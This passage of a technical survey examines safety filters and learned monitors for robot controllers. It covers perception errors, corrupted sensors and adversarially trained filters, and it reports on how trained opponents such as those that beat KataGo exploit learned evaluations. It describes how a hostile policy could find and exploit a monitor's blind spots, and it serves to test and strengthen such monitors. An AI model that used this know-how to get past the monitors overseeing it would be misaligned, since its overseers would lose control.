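$$\min_{s \in X}\big[\nabla h(s)^{\top} a(s) + \alpha(h(s))\big] + \nabla h(\hat x)^{\top} B(\hat x)\,u \;\ge\; 0.$$

The last term uses only the estimate, so the filter can commit to one side of the obstacle. This leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the same action may have a worse effect in another possible state than in the estimated one. The filter can calculate the largest such difference after choosing an action, and the action is certified only if the left-hand side is at least that large.

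A second version, the NMR-CBF, replaces the minimization with a neural network and has no formal guarantee. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated quadrotor runs for each filter and error level.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error level 0.1 | Unsafe runs, error level 0.3 | Runs out of time, error level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Barrier filter with an adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0% |
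| Barrier filter that covers every possible state | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a four-legged robot with a drifting position estimate and a deliberate 15-centimetre offset, the ordinary filter avoided collisions in 7 of 10 trials and the NMR-CBF in all 10. But the final stage of the network's training used simulated runs of a given controller and reduced the margin wherever those runs were safer than required. A different policy might need the larger margin there.

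### Where the policy chooses to go

A task policy can affect a filter's perception by choosing where the machine goes, which every policy that moves a machine does. It can also affect the filter's perception by sharing sensors or learned features with the filter, or by supplying signals that the filter uses.

In another GUARDIAN experiment, a simulated vehicle measured its distance to four landmarks, with perturbations of up to 0.05 in each measurement. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the same perturbation caused much larger position errors in some places than in others. An ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter let the vehicle leave its 10-by-10-metre area. GUARDIAN recalculated the set at every step, became more conservative where the landmarks gave less information, and kept the vehicle inside in all 20 runs. However, it does not recalculate the network's ordinary error $e$,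 so that value is too small if the policy takes the machine to viewpoints where the network is less accurate than it was in calibration.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, explain that this can happen with a non-adversarial policy. Correcting a robot's perception changes its routes, so it may see obstacles from angles missing from the calibration data. Their method finds the worst error from any viewpoint in each of several hundred sample rooms, then enlarges all detected obstacles enough to cover that error in all but a chosen share of new rooms. In 100 simulated test environments, the rate of missed obstacles stayed within the limit, whereas it exceeded the limit at every level tested when calibration used the average viewpoint.

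In principle, the bound holds for any policy because it accounts for the worst viewpoint. In practice, Dixit and colleagues can check only a fixed sample of viewpoints, so they intend the robot's planner to use the same sample. A policy not limited to that sample could reach a viewpoint with a larger error.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a similar guarantee over a limited period. The true state stays safe throughout the period with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided calibrated margins contain the estimator's errors for the whole period with the same probability. If the policy's route makes larger errors more common, the margins may no longer contain them that often.

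### Sensors and features shared with the filter

If the policy and the filter use the same camera, one fault can cause errors in both. Suppose an honest policy and a filter each miss an obstacle in one view out of a thousand. If their errors are independent, they would both miss it once in a million views, but a shared fault could make them both miss it once in a thousand. This calculation applies only if the policy tries to avoid obstacles it sees. An adversarial policy might not, so only the filter's error rate matters, and a separate camera for the filter helps only if it lowers that rate.

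Shared learned features carry a further risk because training can change them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that shared representations and data can cause common-mode failure, in which one error affects several components at once. It also points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, if a robot's reward never depends on whether a glass door is open, training for reward may remove that information from the features. A filter that reads only those features then can't tell whether the door is open, so it can't protect the door, however large its safety margin.

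Engineers can avoid this by giving the filter its own network or freezing the shared features before training the policy. *Physical AI* recommends that a mechanism independent of the policy authorize each action, and that any learned check come with evidence of its calibration, coverage and timing.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter that uses an exact simulator instead of learned perception. Across eight combinations of robot policy and benchmark, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, however, only 63.4% of episodes were safe with the filter, up from 40.4% without it. In each combination, up to seven episodes that had been safe without the filter became unsafe with it. Exact information about the state therefore does not guarantee safety if the filter chooses actions poorly.

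### Signals that the policy supplies

The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* adjusts its margin using a confidence signal from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the policy's observations. The filter becomes stricter when the reconstruction is poor.

The safety certificate holds even if this signal is wrong. Every permitted setting must meet the base filter's condition that any action executed from a certified state passes the base monitor's check. Stricter settings may only add margin, so each setting is at least as safe as the base filter. Because the proof covers one step at a time, the certificate still holds if the setting changes at every step, in any order.

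The race-car version shows this with a barrier function $h$ that measures the car's clearance. The confidence signal chooses a number $\gamma_k$ between 0.08 and 0.55, and the filter requires

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma_k)\,h_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_k \ge h_0\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}(1-\gamma_j) \ge 0.$$

From a clearance of 1 metre, the car may lose at most 8 centimetres in one step when confidence is lowest and 55 centimetres when it is highest. No sequence of confidence values can make the guaranteed clearance negative. A policy that could fake full confidence would loosen the limit only to the highest-confidence setting.

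If the filter's model is wrong, a false signal can still reduce safety. On the slippery track, a constant signal of full confidence would have made the adjustable filter the same as the permissive one, which did not prevent every crash there.

A signal is more dangerous if the proof relies on it being correct. If GUARDIAN took its error bound $e$ from the task policy, a false value could make $X_k$ too small to contain the true state. The filter therefore has to obtain such values independently. It can accept a confidence signal from any source, as long as it enforces the range of permitted settings itself.

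### How many corrupted sensors are too many

GUARDIAN assumes an adversary can alter every pixel, but only slightly. *Secure state estimation* instead assumes an adversary can change some sensors' readings by any amount but cannot alter the others. The task is to work out the state without knowing which sensors are compromised.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove exactly when sensor readings determine the state of a linear system despite an attack. Suppose that honest sensors are noise-free and that at most $s$ sensors are corrupt, the same ones throughout. The readings determine the state uniquely under any attack if and only if the sensors left after removing any $2s$ of them would still determine it.

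To see why, suppose two different states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that some group of $s$ sensors is corrupt. At least $p-2s$ sensors are in neither group, so they are uncorrupted under both assumptions and must give the same readings for both states. That can't happen if those sensors alone determine the state. Therefore, no method can guarantee recovery when half or more of the sensors are corrupt.

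*Secure State Estimation* (2015) relates the limit to error-correcting codes, which can repair a damaged message because valid messages differ from one another in enough places. If $\theta$ is the smallest number such that any $\theta$ sensors suffice, the system can tolerate $s$ corrupt sensors exactly when

$$s < \frac{p-\theta+1}{2}.$$

A system with five sensors can therefore tolerate two corrupt ones if any one sensor is enough to determine the state, but only one corrupt sensor if determining the state takes two. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents methods that can reconstruct the state even when half or more of the sensors are corrupt, if further conditions hold. The paper concludes that an attacker would find it very hard to prevent reconstruction, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

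A filter can sometimes keep the system safe beyond the limit, because it doesn't need to identify the true state. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) calculate every state consistent with the readings and require an action that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them. They assume that the attacker knows the whole system, including the defence. They simulated a vehicle with three of its eight sensors corrupted. Four states were consistent with the readings, and the filter kept the vehicle inside its permitted region without identifying the true one.

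This guarantee holds only if a suitable action always exists, and for some attacks none does. The calculation also grows large, since even three suspect sensors among eight means checking 56 combinations. Tan and colleagues' later filter for a real drone accounts for measurement noise too, and it commands the drone to stop when no action suits every plausible state. In a test, it brought the drone back inside its boundary while one measurement was still corrupted. However, the drone's two sets of readings were copies of a single estimate, so the test didn't show how the filter handles ordinary disagreement between separate sensors.

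A system that uses learned perception may tolerate less corruption than its number of physical sensors implies. If five cameras feed one network, an error in that network can corrupt the whole estimate even when every camera works correctly. The cameras would count as five sensors in the theorem only if they had separate processing that an adversary could not corrupt all at once.

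## Safety filters trained against a simulated adversary

A neural network can also perform the monitor's own calculation. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter is limited to about six state variables because it stores its value function $V$ on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) used about 91 million grid points for a small simulated race car with five state variables, or roughly 39 points per variable. A four-legged robot has 36 state variables, so an equally fine grid would need about $10^{57}$ points.

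Safety filters for walking robots learn from simulation. The race car's networks have about 70,000 parameters. The filter theorem doesn't cover these networks because a learned monitor sometimes approves a dangerous action.

### Learning to survive a hostile disturbance

The method in ISAACS trains three networks together. A safety policy steers the car away from failure, and a disturbance policy pushes it towards failure with any force or model error in the disturbance set $D$. The third network, the *critic*, estimates $Q(x,u,d)$, the smallest safety margin that will follow if the controller takes action $u$ and the disturbance is $d$. After a simulated step to a new state $x'$ with margin $g(x')$, training moves the critic's estimate towards

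$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(x') + \gamma \min\{\,g(x'),\ Q(x',u',d')\,\},$$

where $u'$ and $d'$ are the two policies' next choices and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes the Isaacs recursion, with the networks' choices in place of the exact maximum and minimum. The safety policy learns to raise $Q$ and the disturbance policy learns to lower it.

Two policies that train together may end up suited only to each other. To reduce this risk, Hsu and colleagues keep a leaderboard of the strongest disturbance policies from earlier in training and train the safety policy against those too. They also update the disturbance policy more often than the safety policy, so that it can adapt to the latest safety policy.

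The race car problem is small enough to solve exactly, so the networks can be compared with the exact solution. Against the worst possible disturbance, the learned safety policy failed from 10.4% of the states from which the best controller would have survived. The critic erred mostly on the side of caution, with a false-unsafe rate of 20.4% and a false-safe rate of 1.4%.

### Four filters from the same networks

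The simplest filter allows an action if its learned value is at least zero. A second adds a small margin by requiring a value of at least 0.05. A third simulates one step of the proposed action, then runs the safety policy against the learned disturbance policy.

The fourth version is a robust rollout filter that uses the learned safety policy, treated as an "untrusted oracle", instead of a hand-designed fallback. It simulates that policy without disturbances to get a reference path, then adds a feedback rule that steers the car back whenever a disturbance pushes it off. The filter allows an action if the reachable sets around the path avoid the failure set and the feedback rule never requires more than the actuators can deliver.

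Hsu and colleagues tested the filters from 395 starting states in which the task policy alone would have failed but the safety policy could survive. They applied the exact worst-case disturbance to the car throughout.

| How the filter judges an action | Runs without failure | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value at least 0 | 94% | None |
| Learned value at least 0.05 | 100% | None |
| One simulated match against the learned disturbance | 99% | None |
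| Simulation that covers every disturbance in $D$ | 100% | For 5.1 seconds after each successful check |

The third filter depends on the learned disturbance being strong enough to expose danger. In 12% of the states where the safety policy would lose to the worst disturbance, it beat the learned disturbance in simulation. The fourth filter doesn't use the learned disturbance, and a poor safety policy would only make it more restrictive.

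Two of the filters scored 100%. The fourth filter's guarantee holds for every task policy, whereas the evidence for the filter with the margin is 395 runs without a failure. Those runs put its failure rate below about 0.8%, but only for this task policy and these starting states. The margin is also difficult to choose before the machine is in use.

That guarantee lasts for 5.1 seconds (51 steps of 0.1 seconds), unless the designers add the rollout filter's usual condition on where the reachable sets must end. The working version enlarges the disturbance bounds by 5% to cover errors from its linear approximation of the car, so the proof applies to it only if 5% is enough.

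The fourth filter also restricts the task policy more. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this filter intervened about five times as often as the exact Hamilton-Jacobi filter.

### Gameplay filters on walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues give up the proof of safety so that the robot can move more freely. Their *gameplay filter* simulates a single match against the learned disturbance, but with a stricter condition for winning. Within three simulated seconds, the robot has to reach a stance it can hold indefinitely, without falling first. Filters that only required the robot not to fall became less safe as the simulated period got shorter, because they missed falls that happened just after it ended. With the stance requirement, shortening the period made the filter intervene more often but caused no additional falls.

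If the robot falls in the simulated match, the match shows a disturbance that would defeat the fallback, so the alarm is justified as long as the simulator is accurate. If the robot stays upright, the match shows only that one opponent failed to knock it over. A safety proof would need certainty in this second case, because that is when the filter lets the task policy act.

The simulated adversary could push anywhere on the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons. The experimenters then tested the filter on two real four-legged robots by pulling them with a rope. One of them, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, also walked over an incline and foam mounds, although the training had used only flat ground.

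| Spirit S40 | Runs without a fall, under tugging | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| Learned value as monitor | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, every fall followed a tug of at least 52.7 newtons, slightly above the limit assumed in training. The other robot, a Unitree Go2, stayed up in 8 of 10 runs and fell only under tugs of more than 104 newtons. With its manufacturer's walking controller, it stayed up in 7 of 10. The gameplay filter slowed the S40, which took 41 seconds on average to cross the uneven ground with the filter and 16 seconds without it.

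The safety policy trained against an adversary withstood pushes of at least 100 newtons from each of four directions, while a policy trained with random disturbances withstood 43 newtons from its weakest side. Random pushes rarely combine the worst place, direction and timing, and the chance that they do falls exponentially as the number of ways to push increases.

People pulling a rope may not find the worst combination either. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues therefore froze each controller and trained a new disturbance policy to defeat it. Over 1,000 games, the gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84 to 89% of games with random disturbances, but in only 3% against the disturbance trained to defeat it. The filter that used the learned value fell to 44% against the disturbance trained to defeat it, and to 10% against the one trained to defeat the gameplay filter.

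Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gameplay filter's strength forced its opponent to learn better attacks. That may explain why this opponent was the most harmful to every controller, but 3% is still very low. Nobody can compute how many of the 1,000 starting states a perfect controller would have survived, so we can't tell how far the filter is from the best possible one. The result does show that tests with random disturbances are a poor guide to how the filter performs against an opponent that has adapted to it. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in systems where a failure would be catastrophic.

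The gameplay filter also assumes that the task policy will act as it did in the filter's simulation, an assumption the filter theorem avoids. Checks are slow enough that the robot can request only about 3.5 per second, so the task policy may take several actions before the next result. The filter predicts these actions by running the policy in simulation. A policy with a memory or a random component might act differently on the robot, which would invalidate the filter's approval. Designers could remove the assumption by having the filter approve a fixed list of actions and letting the robot carry out only those.

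### A smoother filter, and a disturbance that answers any action

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the abrupt switch to the fallback with a barrier condition. Their *robust Q-CBF* filter executes the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$\min_{d \in D} Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta(V(x)), \qquad Q(x,u,d) = \min\{\,g(x),\ V(f(x,u,d))\,\},$$

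where $\beta$ is an increasing function, with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(r) \le r$, that sets how much of the safety margin must remain after one step. The filter needs no equations for the robot's motion once it has $Q$ and $V$, so it can work with systems that engineers know only through a simulator.

If $V$ is exact, the filter keeps the system in the largest safe set, whatever the task policy proposes. An acceptable action always exists, because the best action keeps the value at $V(x)$ or above. Every acceptable action leads to a state whose value is at least $\beta(V(x))$ and therefore non-negative.

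In the learned version, a network supplies one disturbance for each state and action, because searching all of $D$ would take too long. Ordinary adversarial training trains this network to produce the worst disturbance for the safety policy's actions. Oh and colleagues point out that it may respond poorly to other actions, which could make the filter exploitable, so they train it further against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs. This prepares the filter for a wider range of behaviour, although all of those controllers were being trained to stay safe. The remaining guarantee is local, covering only disturbance policies whose parameters are close to those of the trained one.

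A simulated Go2 robot under pushes of up to 50 newtons stayed safe in all 50 trials with the Q-CBF filter, in 38% with a switching filter based on a learned value, and in 16% without a filter. The switching filter intervened only at the last moment, when a small error in the value could already cause a safety failure, and its constant switching kept the robot from making much progress.

The disturbance in these trials came from the same network that the Q-CBF filter uses to predict disturbances, so the filter faced the one opponent it modelled exactly. Its fifty successes put its failure rate against that opponent below about 6%. The paper does not report testing the finished robot filter against a disturbance trained against it afterwards, the kind of test that reduced the gameplay filter to 3%. Oh and colleagues did run such a test on an inverted pendulum, a system simple enough that they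 could compute the worst disturbance for each finished filter on a grid. The Q-CBF filter kept all 20 trajectories safe.

### The task policy is not the adversary in training

All three methods train against an adversarial disturbance, not an adversarial task policy. This would be enough if the value function were exact, because the filter would then evaluate every proposed action correctly, regardless of its source. But a learned value function is accurate mainly in the states visited during training, which are the states that the safety policy and the disturbance reached together. On the Go2, the safety policy tries to stay upright while the disturbance pushes on the torso. A task policy commands all twelve leg joints and may put the robot into postures that never occurred in training, where the monitor's errors would not have been exposed and corrected.

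The experiments all used ordinary task policies. Hsu and colleagues used a trajectory optimizer with a penalty for violations, Nguyen and colleagues used a hand-written walking planner, and Oh and colleagues used a standard feedback controller for the pendulum and a path follower for the robot. None of these papers reports a test with a task policy trained to defeat the filter. The stress test for the gameplay filter could be adapted for this purpose by training the task policy instead of the disturbance.

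The outcome of such a test can't be predicted from the 3% result. A hostile task policy loses control as soon as the filter intervenes, whereas a disturbance can keep pushing while the fallback tries to recover. But the task policy largely determines the state in which the fallback takes over. A hostile task policy might do either more or less damage than the trained disturbance, and the two could also act in combination.

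### Robots that compete behind a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* studies a different kind of opponent, a second robot. Two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each has to reach the other's line first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The same filter guards each robot against the other during training and at runtime, while the task policies learn to win.

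In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. A *perfect* filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The paper's theorem is that if two policies are in equilibrium when both players use perfect filters, the filtered policies are also in equilibrium in the original game, provided both players are limited to safe policies.

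To prove this, suppose that one player had a better safe policy. A perfect filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could have used it in the filtered game and done better there too. That contradicts the assumption that the filtered game was in equilibrium. Perfect filtering therefore doesn't worsen a player's result against an opponent that also plays safely. The theorem doesn't cover opponents whose policies can lead to a crash.

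A learned filter makes two kinds of error, and each undermines a different part of this result. If the filter blocks a safe action, the robot may lose its only good reply to some tactic, and an opponent can exploit that gap. If it passes an unsafe action, the robot may fall or collide. According to the paper, how far such errors move the players from equilibrium is an open question.

In a simulated tournament between nine training methods, the policies trained behind the filter won 76.5% of their games. The strongest opponent in the tournament beat them by a net 11% of games, compared with 54 to 75% for the other methods. They were safe in 90.0% of their 31,200 games, so about 3,100 games included a violation. A perfect filter would have allowed none from any state in the safe set. Some violations may have been unavoidable, because a reckless opponent on such a small field might leave no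 way to escape. A real robot also played against a human in ten trials for each role, and was safe in 80% as the attacker and 90% as the defender.

The experimenters also added the finished filter to policies that had trained without it. In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, the safe rate with this filter ranged from 69.1% to 87.9%, depending on the task policy. One policy gained no safety from the filter, and its win rate fell from 68% to 46%. A policy-independent guarantee would have kept all of these policies safe. The learned filter protected some much better than others, even though a violation meant losing the game and none of them had anything to gain from one.

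### Where a learned value is least reliable

Training reduces a network's average error over the states in its data. If only one sample in ten thousand comes from a region, even a large error there barely affects the average, and nothing corrects the network's errors on states outside the data. A hostile policy can exploit states that the network rates as safer than they are.

The learned value in *LEAP-CBF* is prone to errors of this kind. It measures the least total effort a disturbance needs to cause a failure, and a learned adversary estimates this by searching for low-effort ways to cause one. If the adversary misses the one that takes the least effort, the filter overestimates how robust the state is. The paper's guarantees therefore apply only to the exact value.

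A filter also changes which states the machine visits, because overriding an action leads to a different next state. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to run the machine with the filter, label the new states as safe or unsafe, retrain, and repeat until the visited states stop changing. Statistical theory can then bound the filter's error rate, but only over the states that this policy and this filter visit together, so the certificate is specific to that policy. Collecting the data can also be dangerous, because the machine is running with an unfinished filter.

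Tabbara and Sibai instead work with a fixed set of recordings and make the filter pessimistic about anything unfamiliar. Their *conservative control barrier function* $B$ has an extra term in its training loss:

$$L_c = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{x}\ \tau \ln \sum_{v} \exp\!\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big).$$

$x$ runs over the $N$ safe states in the recordings, $v$ runs over randomly chosen actions, and $x'_v$ is the state that a learned model predicts after action $v$. The constants $w$ and $\tau$ set the strength and sharpness of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the term mostly lowers the highest values. If three predicted states have values of 2, 0 and 0 and $\tau$ is 0.5, about 96% of the penalty's gradient falls on the first. Other terms in the loss keep $B$ positive at the recorded safe states, so $B$ falls mainly just outside the data, and the filter steers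 the machine back before it gets far from the recorded states.

In a simulated task where an agent steers around an obstacle using camera images, a policy that imitated the recordings collided in 36% of runs without a filter, in 6% with an ordinary learned barrier and in none of 50 runs with the conservative one. In another task, a simulated swimmer had to respect a speed limit, and a cost of 1 or more counted as unsafe. There, the ordinary barrier was worse than no filter, raising the imitating policy's cost from 2.26 to 5.05, while the conservative barrier lowered it to 0.94. One of the five policies was still unsafe with the conservative barrier, at a cost of 1.40.

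The penalty acts on states that are one random action away from the recordings, as predicted by a model that may be wrong. It can miss some of these states, and a hostile policy would need to exploit only one gap. The experiments barely test this because most of the task policies learned from the same recordings as the filter and were unlikely to leave the states those recordings cover. In the camera task, the conservative filter's only collisions, in 4% of runs, occurred with a simple feedback controller that had not learned from the recordings. Tabbara and Sibai did not test a policy trained against the filter either, and they state that their method has no formal guarantee.

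Oh and colleagues suggest verifying a learned value after training, either by simulating matches at runtime or by calibrating its errors statistically. To restore a guarantee for every task policy, the simulations must cover every disturbance in $D$, as the fourth race-car filter's do. The calibrated errors are estimated from recorded runs, so they depend on the policy that produced those runs.

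## Game-playing programs beaten by opponents trained against them

The learned safety filters in the previous section were tested against simulated pushes, people with ropes and ordinary task policies, but not against a task policy trained to defeat them. Researchers have run the equivalent test on game-playing programs. They take a program that does well against normal opponents, stop its training, and train a new opponent solely to beat it.

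### Opponents that win without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against simulated robots that compete in simple sports. In one sport, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The original robots had learned by *self-play*, competing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The new blocker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, against a runner that was no longer learning. It could observe the runner's actions but not the inside of its network.

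A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker trained against that runner stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but its losses to the normal one rose from 47% to 78%. The adversarial blocker therefore won by affecting what the runner's network observed.

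Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to win, since a blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games. The attack was also weaker when the opponent had fewer options. In sumo wrestling, where a player that falls loses at once, one wrestler fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle the trained opponent. Against two other wrestlers, however, the trained opponent won less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies.

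Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the new blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they trained another blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner.

### KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In this board game, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely.

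KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search looks ahead at possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 128 visits or more, KataGo plays better than any human. The new opponent could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training it could query KataGo's network about any position.

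The first opponent needed 0.13% of KataGo's training compute to win 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won because KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the rules it had trained on. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points one move before KataGo lost by 86. The opponent's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions were not inherently hard to judge.

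Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the outcome. The first opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version. But they repeated the training and produced a second opponent, which exploited KataGo's poor evaluation of large groups of stones that form a closed loop. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

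| Visits per move | Second opponent's win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points. The second opponent was trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and still lost to amateurs.

Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. An expert Go player on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a public Go server.

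### More search

KataGo's search corrects some of its network's errors. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them.

However, the opponent had also adapted to search during training. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games it lost at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before in games it lost at 10 million. The opponent therefore set its traps further ahead against longer searches. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion.

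Filters that simulate the future before approving an action have a similar weakness if they rely on a learned value for the final state. A robust rollout filter avoids this by requiring every simulated path to end in a set of states from which the fallback is known to work indefinitely. KataGo's search has no such requirement. It usually ends long before the game does and relies on the network's evaluation of the positions it reaches.

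### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions that occur during the loop attack. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own retraining, which continued into 2024. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent and the opponent then trained against the latest KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the problem. The table shows how often the newly trained opponents won.

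| Defence | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Opponent's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining until December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Retraining until May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The opponent trained against the transformer used more compute than the transformer did, but only because the transformer had trained for a relatively short time. The transformer played at about the level of the best humans.

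Each retrained program resisted the attacks it was trained against. For example, adding positions from two opponents to KataGo's training cut one opponent's win rate from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. But the next opponent needed only a modified loop attack to beat the retrained program. The variants look much alike to human players, and a novice who has learned to defend against one can defend against the others, but the programs did not generalize from one variant to another.

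In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work if finding them took less compute.

Their results also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of security. Two opponents trained separately against the final program of the nine-round contest won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096, and then stopped improving. Someone who had tried only these two might have concluded that the program was nearly secure at 4,096 visits, but the opponent from the ninth round won 59% of games at that setting.

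### Evidence since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines a transformer with KataGo's type of network. In games that started from positions of the known loop attack, this reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. The test measures resistance to an existing attack, which retraining had also achieved, but not how the network would fare against an opponent trained to beat it.

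The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network reduced the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point. For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports steady gains on held-out tests from training against an automated attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that such training made adaptive attacks succeed less often, but they still sometimes worked.

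### How far a monitor resembles a Go program

In a safety filter, the task policy corresponds to the trained opponent, and a learned monitor corresponds to KataGo's evaluation. Both the monitor and the evaluation are fitted to the states that came up in training, and the methods that produced them can also train a policy to find states where they are wrong. The second Go opponent needed about a million games. Engineers who train a task policy in simulation behind a learned filter may give it as many attempts without intending an attack.

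A safety margin may not solve this problem. A monitor that approved moves only when KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeded 99.5% would have approved the last move in all 250 sampled games. The predicted score was off by an average of about 221 points on a board with 361 intersections, and a margin that large would also rule out almost every ordinary position.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. KataGo's evaluation doesn't restrict its opponent's moves, but a filtered policy can reach the monitor's errors only through actions the filter approves. KataGo also has to move every turn and has no safe default, whereas a filter can refuse anything unfamiliar and switch to its fallback.

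But a filter may also have fewer chances to correct a mistake. KataGo often had several moves left in which it could have saved the game. A filter can fail by approving a single action that puts the machine in a state from which no controller can recover.

A filter's task may also be much simpler than Go. The original loop attack won only on boards of 12 by 12 points or larger, and Tseng and colleagues expect smaller boards to be easier to defend because they allow fewer possible games. For a system as small as the simulated race car, engineers can check a learned monitor against the exact solution and correct it or add a justified margin, but they cannot do this for a four-legged robot. The sports robots were also far simpler than Go, yet opponents trained against them still beat them.

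None of these studies tested a safety filter, so their win rates do not predict how often one would fail. The closest direct evidence is still the walking robot whose success rate fell to 3% against a disturbance trained to defeat its filter. The game results do give strong reason to presume that a learned monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy against a policy trained to exploit it. They also suggest testing a monitor by freezing the complete filter, training several new task policies to cause violations, and reporting how much compute the training used. If the filter is then retrained, the test has to be repeated with new policies. If none of the policies causes a violation, that shows only that these training runs found no weakness.

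### Why a valid proof is different

No one ever proved that KataGo would win. Mathematicians have proved that idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which would leave an opponent nothing to exploit. Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo had not reached one, so its training did not meet the conditions of those proofs.

Parts of Go allow proofs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems about whether a group of stones can survive. The proof of each solution is a tree that contains a successful reply to every move the opponent could make, so no amount of training helps an opponent against a player who follows the tree.

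The filter theorem applies to every proposed action, so if its premises hold, an adversarial policy cannot find an action that breaks the guarantee. Losses by game-playing programs without such a proof are not evidence against the theorem.

The hard-coded passing rule worked like a safety filter, blocking a pass unless an exact calculation showed that passing was harmless. This guarantee held against the second opponent, which won none of its games through an early pass. But that opponent won by capturing stones, which the rule was not designed to prevent. In the terms of the filter theorem, the failure set was incomplete. The rule also sometimes forced KataGo to make a damaging move when it should have passed, and another trained opponent learned to exploit this.

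## Safety margins calibrated on one policy and used on another

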